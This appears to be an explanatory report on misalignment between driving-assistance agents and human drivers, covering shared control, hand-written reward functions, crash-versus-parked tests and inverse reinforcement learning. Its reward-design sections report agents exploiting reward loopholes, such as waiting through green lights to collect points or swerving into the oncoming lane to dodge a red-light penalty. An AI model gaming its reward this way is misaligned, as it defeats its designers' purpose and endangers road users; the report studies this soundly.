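# Misalignment between a driving-assistance agent and its human driver

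## What a driving-assistance agent does and what misalignment means

A driving-assistance agent is software that steers, brakes or accelerates a car together with a human driver. It chooses its actions to meet a goal, which engineers either wrote down or obtained by training the software on examples of driving. Misalignment is a difference between this goal and the driver's goals. It may cause the car to slow down when the driver meant to speed up, or to stay in a lane the driver meant to leave. Misalignment matters for safety because the driver usually remains responsible for a car they only partly control.

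A driver is on a country road with one lane in each direction, where traffic keeps to the right. A lorry ahead is doing 70 km/h. The driver would like to do 90 and wants to pass on the left, through the oncoming lane, which is empty for a long way. The system is working properly. Its cameras detect the lorry and the empty lane, and the agent is able to overtake, but its goal gives overtaking a lower score than the driver would and favours staying behind.

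### Reward function and policy

The formula behind that score is the reward function. It assigns a number to each step of driving, and the agent tries to make the total as large as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the function deducts 1 point for every second spent well below the chosen speed and 60 points for entering the oncoming lane, and that the agent plans 40 seconds ahead. Staying behind the lorry loses 40 points, while passing after five seconds loses 65, so the agent stays. A driver who would deduct only 20 points for entering the oncoming lane would lose 25 by passing, and so would pass. A policy is the rule an agent or a driver uses to choose an action in each situation, and here changing one number in the reward function produces a different policy.

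DeCastro, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Dreaming to Assist*, built a disagreement of this kind into a racing simulator. Their artificial drivers all had the same task rewards: a penalty for collisions, a penalty for leaving the track and a bonus for reaching the finish. Each group of drivers then received one further term, so that some tried to overtake the car ahead and others tried to stay behind it:

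r_driver = r_task + r_objective

The task rewards favour neither objective. An assistant with only those rewards can keep the car on the track, but it has no basis for helping one driver pass and holding another back.

### What cars on sale do

Cars on sale differ in how much of the driving the agent does. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the industry's usual scale, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). Lane keeping assistance, which nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line, falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver selects and slows the car to keep its distance from the one ahead. Lane centring steers continuously. A car with either of these functions is at Level 1, and a car that runs both at once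 is at Level 2, as PAVE's educational handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains.

Level 2 now covers far more than motorway cruising. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) uses the informal industry label "L2++" for systems that do most of the driving in a city while a human supervises. Behind the lorry, adaptive cruise control drops to 70 and stays there until the driver steers out. A newer supervised system may decide whether to change lanes. On roads with several lanes, Tesla's system needs no confirmation before a lane change, according to the owner's manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, though the driver can request one with the indicator or cancel it.

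Some of these products follow fixed rules and others learn. Ordinary adaptive cruise control follows a fixed rule, using the speed and following distance the driver sets. Hyundai Motor Group described its older cruise control in roughly those terms when it announced a version that learns the driver's habits. Manuals now describe such functions, including Kia's *Based on driving style*, which matches the cruise control's following distance, acceleration and reaction speed to the way the driver drives. It keeps adjusting these settings, but learns only while the driver is driving manually.

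Tesla's system learns from many drivers at once. Nebot and Berrio Perez date this approach to version 12, in 2024, when a single neural network replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules. They describe a common way of training such systems in two phases. The network first learns to copy competent human drivers from fleet recordings. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error, scored by a reward function, towards wider safety margins, smoother driving and fewer interventions by the driver. A driver's correction can enter the training data for the whole fleet and so affect a later update. They also list Rivian and a partnership of Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia among those planning similar products. The Mercedes system is due in Germany from late 2026, according to electrive's *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026*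 (2026).

### Shared control, traded control and blending

In shared control, driver and agent act on the car at the same time. In traded control they take turns, with one of them in charge at any moment. (Usage varies. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) counts switching between the two as one form of shared control.)

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, implemented both shared and traded control in one driving simulator at Delft University of Technology. In the shared, haptic version, a motor applied a turning force to the steering wheel that the driver could feel and resist, and the motor's and driver's combined force steered the car. In the traded version, the agent's authority dropped to zero when the driver applied a turning force above a small threshold (0.2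 newton metres). The agent regained authority gradually once the driver's force had stayed below the threshold for more than a second.

Cars on the market differ in the same way. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, reported what happens when a driver gently moves the car from one side of its lane to the other. The Ford and Nissan systems kept assisting and let the driver choose the position in the lane, while the General Motors and Tesla systems stopped centring the car. Most of the 1,260 owners surveyed thought their own system stayed on, including many who were wrong. BMW now advertises assistance that stays on when the driver lightly steers, brakes or accelerates. IIHS favours this design, and warns in its *automation safeguards test and rating protocol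 V1* that a system that switches off at every touch of the wheel gives drivers a reason to stop steering. But IIHS tested small adjustments within a lane, not larger manoeuvres such as pulling out to pass a lorry.

The simplest way to combine two commands is a weighted average. If u_driver is the driver's command, for instance a steering angle, and u_agent is the agent's, then the car carries out

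u = (1 − a) u_driver + a u_agent

The weight a, between 0 and 1, is the agent's share of authority. At a = 0 the human controls the machine alone, and at a = 1 the agent does. *BlenDAgger* (2026) uses the same convention in robotics. If the driver behind the lorry turns the wheel 6 degrees to the left and the agent commands 0 degrees, or straight ahead, the combined command is 3 degrees to the left with a = 0.5 and 1.2 degrees with a = 0.8. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) notes that traded control is the special case in which a jumps between 0 and 1.

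*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls this linear blending a de facto standard for shared control, and notes how much research goes into rules for setting the weights. But the weight a only sets how authority is divided, regardless of whether the driver and the agent agree. *Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) examined the effect of the weighting with a mathematical model of the driver in a steer-by-wire car, where software stands between the steering wheel and the road wheels. When the task was to follow a path, giving the automation more weight reduced the driver's effort and improved the tracking. When the driver had to avoid an obstacle and the automation's plan differed, giving the automation more weight made the driver work harder to avoid the collision. Averaging two opposed commands may also produce a movement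 that neither plan included.

So there may be no single good value of a. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, concluded from a user study that the weight should vary with the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and even with the individual user. Haptic shared control partly avoids this problem, since the driver can shift the balance at any time by pushing harder.

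### Four meanings of "what the driver wants"

"What the driver wants" can mean what the driver does. Kia's learning cruise control uses this definition and learns from how the driver usually drives. If the driver has usually hung back behind lorries, the system will too. But a record of someone's driving also includes times when they tailgated because they were late or drove slowly because they were talking, and they may not want the system to copy that.

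It can also mean what the driver says. A Tesla driver picks one of five speed profiles, from Sloth, which stays under the speed limit, to Mad Max, which drives fastest and changes lanes most often. Chill, one of the milder profiles, keeps to slower lanes and makes few lane changes. A driver who chose Chill, perhaps weeks ago, expressed a general preference about driving, which gives the agent little guidance on what to do about this lorry today.

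A driver's intention at a given moment can differ from both their chosen setting and their usual habits. Someone who chose Chill and normally hangs back may still have decided to pass now. BMW's motorway assistant checks for the driver's current intention when it proposes a lane change, treating a glance at the exterior mirror as consent.

There is also what the driver would endorse, given time to think and knowledge of the facts. A driver who pulls out and then learns that a motorcycle was approaching would probably say the car should have stayed where it was. Neither a settings menu nor a cabin camera can capture this judgement, so an agent can at best estimate it.

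From here on, a driver's preference means how the driver would rank the possible ways of driving a stretch of road. Habits and settings are evidence of that ranking. An intention is narrower, covering only the manoeuvre the driver means to carry out now.

An agent that matched its driver perfectly could still break the law or endanger other people. A driver may habitually overtake where the markings forbid it, select the fastest profile, intend to pass and defend the decision afterwards, but the people in the oncoming car have not agreed to the risk. George and colleagues use a framework called meaningful human control, which requires automation to respond to the reasons of the relevant humans. In driving, those humans can include regulators and manufacturers as well as the driver.

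### Misalignment, perception errors and lack of skill

An agent is misaligned with its driver when its goal ranks the possible ways of driving differently from the driver's goal. The term does not imply that either is at fault. If the agent stays behind the lorry because its cameras have detected a motorcycle that the driver missed, it acts against the driver's intention but does what the driver would endorse on reflection. Calling an agent misaligned therefore requires specifying which sense of what the driver "wants" is meant.

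Other faults can produce the same behaviour. The agent might stay behind because its sensors report an oncoming car that does not exist, which is a perception error. Or it might aim to pass but be unable to judge the gap, which is a lack of skill. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a common cause of this lack of skill: a network trained by imitation handles rare situations poorly because it has few examples to copy. Better sensors fix the perception error and better training fixes the lack of skill, but neither removes a difference in goals, and a more capable agent may only pursue the wrong plan more effectively.

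Drivers have trouble telling these causes apart. In every assisted trial of the Delft experiment, the car steered towards a motorcyclist unless the driver intervened, to imitate a system that had failed to detect the rider. The simulated fault was therefore a perception error rather than a difference in goals. Yet the 24 participants agreed less that the vehicle understood their intentions when their steering forces conflicted more with the automation's (p = 0.001). The automation followed a pre-recorded path throughout and did not estimate anyone's intentions. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary because the participants were few, young and all from one university community. Still, drivers' complaints that a car "misunderstood" them are weak evidence about which fault occurred.

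### When both sides adapt

Melman, Beckers and Abbink (2020), in *Mitigating undesirable emergent behavior arising between driver and semi-automated vehicle*, argue that treating the driver's and the agent's goals and habits as fixed, as this report has so far, leaves out much of the problem. Engineers often train a vehicle's algorithms on people driving without assistance, but people drive differently once the assistance is active. Some reject help that would benefit them (disuse), and others rely on it too much (misuse). A vehicle that keeps learning then learns from this altered behaviour and changes its own, and the driver adapts again. The result is emergent behaviour, which neither shows alone and which nobody can fully predict by studying them separately.

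Their example is a driver who feels supported and so takes more risks. The vehicle responds with more support and gradually replaces the driver, who is then poorly prepared when the car meets a situation it wasn't designed for. With the lorry, the loop might run the other way. The driver, tired of being held back, starts wrenching the wheel to get past. An agent that learns from this may learn that the driver likes abrupt overtaking, when the driver only wanted to overrule it.

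Melman and colleagues propose three remedies. Designers should build knowledge of how drivers behave into the vehicle's algorithms and reward functions, including drivers' tendency to settle for acceptable rather than optimal driving. They should also predict how drivers will change in response to the assistance, such as by speeding when they have steering guidance. Because any model of drivers is a simplification, some mismatches will remain, and the car should let drivers feel and correct them. The paper recommends haptic shared control for this as long as drivers stay responsible.

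This short position paper is based on the group's earlier experiments. It reports that test-track and simulator studies favour combining the three remedies, but gives no figures. In the experiment it describes most fully, drivers adapted to steering guidance that followed a designed rule, so the evidence is better for drivers adapting to a vehicle than for a driver and a vehicle learning from each other.

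## Errors in a hand-written reward function

The agent in the lorry example stayed behind the lorry because someone had set a 60-point penalty for using the oncoming lane. An engineer who writes a reward function by hand has to choose many such numbers, and a bad choice gives the agent a goal that neither the engineer nor the driver has. Most of the research on this problem concerns driverless cars in simulators, but it also applies to driving assistance because an agent that assists a driver may also be maximising a hand-written reward function.

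### Turning driving into a sum

The engineer lists what matters about a drive and finds something measurable for each item. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a typical formula, which adds four terms at every time step:

R = R_distance + R_speed + R_centre + R_end

The distance term rewards progress along the lane in the right direction, and the speed term rewards speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. The centre term deducts points as the car moves away from the middle of its lane. The end term is a one-time bonus for completing the route or a one-time penalty for crashing or leaving the road. Many designers add a term for comfort. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) sorted the terms they found into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules. Collision penalties, speed control and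 distance from the lane centre are still among the most common terms, according to *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025).

Few people would object to rewarding progress and penalising collisions, but the weights are harder to set because the designer has to decide how many metres of progress offset a collision. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs two rewards for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, that both penalise entering the oncoming lane. In the reward published with the simulator in 2017, a car that moves fully into that lane loses 2 points, the same number it earns for two metres of progress, and gets them back when it returns. In a reward from 2018, the car loses 1,000 points for each second in the oncoming lane, while driving at 90 instead of 70 km/h earns 200 extra points a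 second where the speed limit allows it. An agent with the 2017 reward has almost no reason to stay behind a slow lorry rather than overtake it in the oncoming lane. With the 2018 reward, an agent that spent eight seconds in that lane would need 40 seconds of the faster driving to make up for the lost points.

Designers mostly find these weights by trial and error. Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights until the agent drove acceptably. Weights found this way suit the algorithm, training time and roads the designer used, and may work badly with others. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in money, so that the weights come from outside the training process. The US Department of Transportation, for instance, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Knox and colleagues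 offer this as a direction for research and did not build such a reward.

*Driving is a Game* (2025) varied the weights in a driving planner's reward and found only a minor effect on its score on a set of difficult scenarios. Removing a term lowered the score more, especially when it was the progress term. Removing a term is the same as setting its weight to zero, so the two results are consistent if only extreme changes to the weights do much harm. An overall benchmark score also may not show how a planner weighs the risk of a rare crash against progress.

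### Reward shaping

Knox and colleagues at Bosch, the University of Texas at Austin and Sony AI reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They devised eight tests for a reward function, most of which need only the formula, not a trained agent. They studied ten of the papers in detail. Nine of those left out part of the problem's definition, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers.

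One test checks for reward shaping, which is giving points for behaviour that should lead to good driving as well as for good driving itself. Keeping to the middle of the lane is an example, because it isn't the purpose of a journey. Shaping is tempting because it speeds up learning. An agent that gets all its points at the end of a long drive has little information about which of its thousands of actions helped.

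Reward shaping gives an agent hints about how to behave, and the agent may collect points for following the hints at the expense of the result. Of the 19 papers that Knox and colleagues reviewed, 13 used shaping and two more arguably did. One penalised every lane change, which would discourage a car from moving away from a vehicle that was driving erratically. Another rewarded overtaking. A racing agent missed the best line through bends, which its developers attributed partly to a reward that kept it in the middle of the track. Some mathematical forms of shaping are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but none of the eight papers with shaping that Knox and colleagues studied in detail discussed such a guarantee.

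### A crash or a parked car

Another test checks whether the reward function ranks two drives the way people would. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space, and they expected everyone to prefer the second. They could calculate both scores for nine of the ten papers, since collisions were impossible in the tenth. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher. The table shows three of those seven, followed by one of the two that passed.

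| Reward function | Crash halfway | Parked | Trip completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published with the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Camera-based driving in CARLA, 2018 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Two-level planner in CARLA, 2020 | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Crossing intersections, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

In the top row, the car earns 500 points for 500 metres and 3 for gaining speed, then loses 2 for ending up in the wrong lane. It loses 0.00002 points for the damage itself, as much as it earns for 0.02 millimetres of progress. The 2020 planner's reward deducts points for every second below the desired speed, so a car that stays parked until time runs out scores far worse than one that crashes. These totals depend on assumptions, including a trip of 1 km where a paper gave no length, but Knox and colleagues expect other reasonable assumptions to give the same ranking.

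All nine rewards score a completed trip highest, so an agent that can drive safely gains nothing by crashing. The ranking of the other outcomes matters when the agent can't drive safely. In thick fog, a sensible person might stay at home, while an agent with one of the seven faulty rewards would set off. For a driving-assistance agent, the equivalent of staying parked is usually staying behind the lorry or leaving the decision to the driver.

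### The indifference point

A reward can rank the crash last and still accept far too many crashes. To measure this, Knox and colleagues compare a certain outcome, staying parked, with a gamble between completing the trip and crashing. The indifference point is the probability of success, p, at which both have the same expected score. If G is the total score of a drive, then

G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

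Suppose that a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and deducts 105 for a collision, and that the trip is 10 km long. Completing it scores 10. A crash halfway scores 5 − 105 = −100, and staying parked scores 0. So

0 = 10p − 100(1 − p), which gives p = 10/11

The agent scores the same on average by driving as by staying parked when ten of every eleven trips succeed. The ten successful trips cover 100 km in total and the failed one covers 5 km, so the agent crashes once per 105 km. If it crashes less often than that, it scores more by driving.

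The distance equals the penalty because, at the indifference point, the points earned between one crash and the next exactly offset the penalty for a crash, however long each trip is. A standard of one crash per million kilometres therefore requires a penalty of 1,000,000 points, about 9,500 times the 105-point penalty. Trip length does affect the crash-or-parked test, however. With a penalty of 105, crashing halfway through a 300 km journey scores 150 − 105 = 45, which is better than staying parked.

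Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the two published rewards that had passed the crash-or-parked test. The reward for crossing intersections was indifferent at p = 0.835, or about five successful crossings per crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is a crash every 110 metres. The reward for driving among pedestrians was indifferent at about one crash per kilometre. For comparison, they estimated the rate of police-recorded crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17, and multiplied it by 37 to represent drunk driving. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allowed crashes 2,000 times as often as this estimate for drunk teenagers.

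The comparison is rough. Police records miss minor collisions, and the two simulated tasks consist of short, difficult stretches where crashes are more likely than on ordinary roads. One of the other seven rewards was for a racing game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards. Still, only very large corrections would close a gap of 2,000.

The same calculation works for a single manoeuvre. With the driver's numbers from the lorry example, a successful pass scores 15 points more than staying behind. Suppose a crash while passing scores 1,500 points less than staying behind. Although this penalty looks severe next to the other deductions, 100 successful passes offset it, so an agent that crashed once in 200 attempts would still score more by overtaking than by staying behind.

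### The agent that refuses to move

Small penalties have a practical purpose. An untrained agent crashes constantly. If the penalty for each crash is a million points, the agent may learn that standing still is its best choice, and then it never gets the practice it needs to drive well.

Knox and colleagues answer that the agent need not start untrained. The designer can first train it to copy human drivers, as Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. Alternatively, the designer can decide on the proper penalty first, begin training with a small fraction of it, and raise it as the agent improves. A penalty that suits a beginner would need to grow anyway, and the designer still judges the finished agent by the full penalty.

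This is a plausible answer, but Knox and colleagues did not test it. They list an experiment as future work, to show that an agent can learn from a reward that passes their tests for shaping, ranking and risk.

### Loopholes and missing terms

A loophole is a way of earning reward that defeats the designer's purpose. Knox and colleagues found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because designers had noticed them during trial and error and adjusted the reward.

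Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, trained agents in the CARLA simulator with a widely used reward from an earlier system, Roach. The reward gives points at every step for driving at the desired speed, which is zero at a red light, so a car earns points for as long as it stands there. Some agents learned to stay stopped through the green light and wait for the next red. Many of them stopped doing this with more training, but the finished agents still slowed down as they approached green lights.

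In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) penalised their agent for crossing a line on the road while the light was red. The line covered only the lanes entering the junction, so the agent sometimes moved into the oncoming lane and drove around it. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected. Most of the others arose because the training simulator and the test defined running a red light differently.

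When a reward function has no term for something, the agent is indifferent to it. Sisask and colleagues did not penalize their agent for ignoring stop signs, because their map did not distinguish stop signs from give-way signs. The agent generally stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Of its 117 stop-sign violations, 62% occurred when there was no vehicle it needed to give way to, but 14% created a danger.

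A driver in the car would notice a missing comfort term first. Suppose the agent can slow down for the lorry by braking gently from far back or hard at the last moment. Under the reward of 1 point per kilometre and −105 for a crash, both score the same as long as the car doesn't hit anything. If the reward also penalises lost time, late braking scores higher because the car keeps its speed for longer. Until the car brakes, the driver can't tell whether it has detected the lorry. Knox and colleagues describe how passengers fear that a human driver hasn't seen a danger when the driver has seen it but brakes later than they would like. Nine of the publications that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed had no comfort term.

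A reward function that penalises harsh braking can still allow braking that some drivers dislike. Sisask and colleagues deduct points when acceleration or braking exceeds 3 m/s². Their agent chooses from a few fixed values, including 2.67 and 4 m/s², so it can brake at 2.67 m/s² without penalty. That would stop a car travelling at 90 km/h in a little over nine seconds, which some drivers would accept and others would find unpleasant at every junction. A stronger penalty also has a drawback. Abouelazm and colleagues note that penalising hard braking can conflict with safety, because an emergency may require it.

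Lane position raises a similar problem. A driver passing a lorry on a motorway may keep to the far side of the lane to leave more room. The four-term formula above deducts points for being off-centre and gives none for the extra space, so an agent using it would steer back towards the lorry.

### Goals misstated through wrong expectations

People choose a reward by imagining what the agent will do with it, and Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Expectation Alignment* that many errors start there. Someone with a clear goal and sound reasoning can still write the wrong reward if they are mistaken about the agent. The red-light loophole can be read as an example. A penalty for crossing the line works if the car stays in its lane, and the designers probably assumed it would.

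Mechergui and Sreedharan define the error by comparing the person's model of the agent and its surroundings with a model of how they really work. The person expects the agent to reach some situations and avoid others. A reward looks adequate to the person if every policy they think the agent might choose would meet those expectations. The reward is misspecified if at least one of the policies that score highest in the real situation would violate an expectation.

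In one example, an agent has two switches, one leading to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one. A supervisor who has confused the switches rewards the agent for pressing the unsafe one, and would think that rewarding it for pressing the safe one was a mistake. The example proves that there may be no single reward function that is correct both in the supervisor's model and in reality.

The example depends on attaching the points to the switches. If the supervisor rewarded reaching the safe state, the agent would press the correct switch whatever the supervisor believed. This supports Knox and colleagues' advice to reward outcomes instead of the means to them. That advice doesn't solve the whole problem, since people also leave out outcomes they never imagined.

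*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2023) uses a household robot to illustrate how a user can leave out a condition. A user asks for tea, and the robot makes it with poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard because they are the closest. The user wanted good leaves but didn't think to mention them. The robot can work out what the user expected to happen and ask about specific details. Asking "is that all you want?" would not help much, because people don't list conditions they can't imagine being broken.

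A driver can make the same mistake with a settings menu. Suppose a driver sets the cruise control to 90 km/h with a long following distance, expecting the car to pass slower traffic. The car stays behind a slower lorry, because the driver chose settings that would have suited a system that changes lanes, and this one doesn't.

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested their question-asking method on small grid-world puzzles. The program already had a model of the person's mistaken beliefs, and it got its answers from a stored answer key instead of a real person. The work explains how people can misstate a goal, but provides no evidence on how often drivers do so.

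### Driving rewards from 2025 and 2026

Jaeger and colleagues set out to avoid complicated sums. Their reward at each time step is

r = (percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − T

The penalty factors lie between 0 and 1 and reduce the points for faults such as speeding. A collision ends the drive, and T deducts 1 point. A completed route without faults scores 100, a crash halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49, and staying parked scores 0. This reward fails the crash-or-parked test, as the seven older ones did, because a crash scores worse than staying parked only if it happens within the first 1% of the route. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small so that, early in training, the agent would not be penalised for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues had tried to answer the same objection.

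Measuring progress as a share of the route has another weakness, which Knox and colleagues had pointed out. A car that always stops halfway averages 50 points, and so does a car that completes half its trips and declines the rest. The researchers would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

Jaeger and colleagues did make progress on reward shaping. They trained agents with the Roach reward and with their own simpler reward, then compared them on a driving score that combines route completion with penalties for infractions. When they increased the data in each training update from 256 samples to 1,024, the Roach agents' score fell from 34 points to 2. On many routes those agents got stuck standing still, where they still earned reward for position and direction. Agents with the simpler reward rose from 21 to 38, and reached 64 after much longer training. Jaeger and colleagues also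 argue that the best policy under their reward is the best under the benchmark, since both give full marks for completing the route without an infraction. That is true of a perfect driver, but the crash-or-parked test is about how a reward ranks imperfect drivers.

The reward function of Sisask and colleagues does better on this test. Under their evaluation settings, the agent earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, about five seconds apart, and loses 1 + 0.1v points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 50 km/h, it loses about 2.4 points for a collision. If we ignore some much smaller terms, a trip of eight waypoints scores 2 if completed, −1.4 if the car crashes halfway, and 0 if it stays parked. This ranking is correct, but the indifference point is one crash per 0.7 km. On a trip of twenty waypoints or more, crashing halfway would again score higher than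 staying parked.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Without the reward's speed and progress terms, an agent that completes two trips for every five collisions with vehicles scores the same as one that stays parked. For collisions with pedestrians or cyclists, the same is true at three trips for every five collisions.

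These ratios don't predict how often a trained agent will crash. Sisask and colleagues modelled their reward on that of Gigaflow, an earlier system whose developers reported more than 3 million simulated kilometres between collisions or departures from the road. An agent that crashes can also lose the points it would have earned afterwards, so a capable agent has good reason to avoid crashing even when the penalty is small. The indifference point matters when the agent can't drive safely and has to choose between a risky action and doing nothing.

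Some newer reward functions multiply terms that older ones added, which changes how much a driver's discomfort can affect the score. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) uses a reward that multiplies the agent's points for progress by factors for speed, lane position, comfort and other qualities. The comfort factor can't fall below 0.5, so discomfort can reduce those points by at most half. A rough ride that makes progress therefore still scores higher than making no progress, regardless of what the driver would prefer.

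Abouelazm and colleagues doubt that engineers can check for every loophole by hand in a task as complex as driving, and propose software that generates dangerous situations automatically. Engineers can also estimate the reward weights from recorded driving instead of choosing them. Knox and colleagues recommend applying the same tests to those estimates, because there is usually no known correct reward to compare them with.

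## Errors in a goal learned from the driver's behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the usual technique for estimating reward weights from recorded driving. It looks for a reward function that would explain the recorded behaviour. A driver who passes most lorries, for instance, presumably places only a small penalty on using the oncoming lane. The estimate can be wrong even when the recordings are accurate, because the software has to assume how a driver's preferences affect their driving. People may also not want a car that drives the way they do.

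### How inverse reinforcement learning works

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds behaviour that scores well. Ng and Russell set out the inverse problem in 2000. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to give artificial agents reward functions to act on. They also argued that a reward function is often a more compact description of behaviour than a policy. A reward function is useful in a car because it can score actions on a road the driver has never used.

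The engineer first chooses the features, which are measurable properties of a stretch of driving, such as speed, braking or the distance to the car ahead. Each feature f has a weight w. The reward of a trajectory τ (the car's path and speed over some period) is the weighted sum

R(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + ...

The engineer then needs a rule that connects this reward to what a driver does. Because nobody drives with perfect consistency, the most common rule makes better trajectories more likely without making them certain:

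P(τ) = exp(b R(τ)) / Σ exp(b R(τ′))

The sum covers every trajectory τ′ the driver could have chosen. The constant b sets how consistent the driver is. At b = 0 all trajectories are equally likely, and with a very large b the driver almost always picks the best one. Researchers call a driver who follows this rule noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational.

Most algorithms then alternate between two steps, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) outlines. They predict how someone with the current weights would drive, then adjust the weights to bring the prediction closer to the recordings. Under the exponential rule, they raise the weight of any feature more common in the recordings than in the prediction, and stop when the feature averages match.

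In *Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration* (2015), Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard applied the method to individual drivers. The user demonstrates a style by driving, and the software fits the weights to it. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) counts this among the studies that assume people want a car to match their own style. Researchers still use the method to model drivers. *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (2026) recommends it because it avoids subjective assumptions about drivers' priorities. Engineers who use it don't have to guess the weights, but they still have to choose the features and the rule that links reward to behaviour.

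### How a tendency becomes a rule

Suppose a driver follows other cars at a time headway of 1 second for 70% of the time and 2 seconds for the other 30%. At 90 km/h, these are gaps of 25 and 50 metres. Dividing one probability by the other cancels the sum in the formula and leaves

0.7 / 0.3 = exp(b (R₁ − R₂))

b (R₁ − R₂) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) ≈ 0.85

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the shorter and the longer gap. The recordings determine only this product. With b = 1 the shorter gap is worth 0.85 points more than the longer one, and with b = 10 it is worth 0.085 more.

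An agent that maximises R chooses the gap with the higher score, however small the difference. The shorter gap scores higher, so the agent keeps 1 second all the time, although the driver only tended to. It would do the same if the driver had kept 1 second for 51% of the time, which gives a product of only 0.04.

The engineer could instead have the agent choose at random, leaving more room 30% of the time, as the driver did. But the driver may have had reasons for leaving more room on particular occasions. The agent would leave more room on only 30% of those occasions, and would sometimes do so when the driver saw no need.

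### Several rewards that fit the same driving

In the lorry example, staying behind for 40 seconds loses 40 points, and passing after five seconds loses 5 points plus the penalty for entering the oncoming lane. A driver who always passes could therefore have any penalty below 35. A driver with a penalty of 5 and a driver with a penalty of 20 would both pass the lorry. But if the lorry will turn off in 15 seconds, staying behind loses only 15 points. Passing loses 10 points for the first driver and 25 for the second, so the first passes and the second waits. An agent that has only recordings of long stretches behind lorries can't distinguish between these two drivers.

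Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity of this kind remains under the most common models of behaviour. They expect that some of it can't be removed, because people can do the same thing for different reasons. An agent that only needs to imitate the driver in familiar situations can use either penalty, but one that is meant to act on the driver's preferences in new situations needs the right one. Earlier research that Skalse and Abate review shows that data from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Here, recordings of the driver behind lorries that were about to turn off would distinguish a penalty of 5 from one of 20.

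The penalty for a collision is especially hard to infer because recordings of ordinary driving contain very few collisions. If the driver never crashed, a larger penalty always fits the data slightly better. The learned penalty then depends on when the engineer stops the fitting or what limit they set. A learned reward could therefore fail Knox and colleagues' comparison of a crash with a parked car, even though no one chose a bad penalty.

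### Missing features

A driver might keep a 1-second gap in dry weather and a 2-second gap in rain. If the features include whether the road is wet, the software can learn both gaps. Without that feature, the driver looks inconsistent in the recordings, and the agent follows at 1 second in the rain.

Bobu (2023), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, argues that designers can't list every feature that matters to people. When a robot hands someone a cup of coffee, its designers have probably considered efficient movement and the angle of the cup. The user may also care how close the cup comes to them or to their laptop, and people differ in what they consider close. Bobu proposes that people teach such features to the robot directly. The robot would also estimate how well its existing features explain the person's behaviour and treat low confidence as a sign that a feature is missing.

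A warning of this kind would be useful in a car, but low confidence could mean either that the agent has no feature for rain or that the driver is inconsistent. The agent may also give no warning when a missing feature coincides with one it has. In recordings from a wet winter, a driver who keeps back from lorries because of the spray looks the same as one who dislikes being near lorries, although the two would behave differently in dry weather.

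### Errors and constraints mistaken for preferences

The exponential rule compares what the driver did with everything they could have done, so an error about which options were available can change the result completely. Suppose that 60% of the recordings come from dense traffic, where other cars immediately fill any 2-second gap and the driver has to accept 1 second. The other 40% come from open roads, where the driver keeps 2 seconds three times out of four. The totals are again 70% at 1 second and 30% at 2 seconds.

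| Recordings used | Share at 1 second | Share at 2 seconds | b (R₁ − R₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70% | 30% | 0.85 |
| Open roads only | 10% | 30% | −1.10 |

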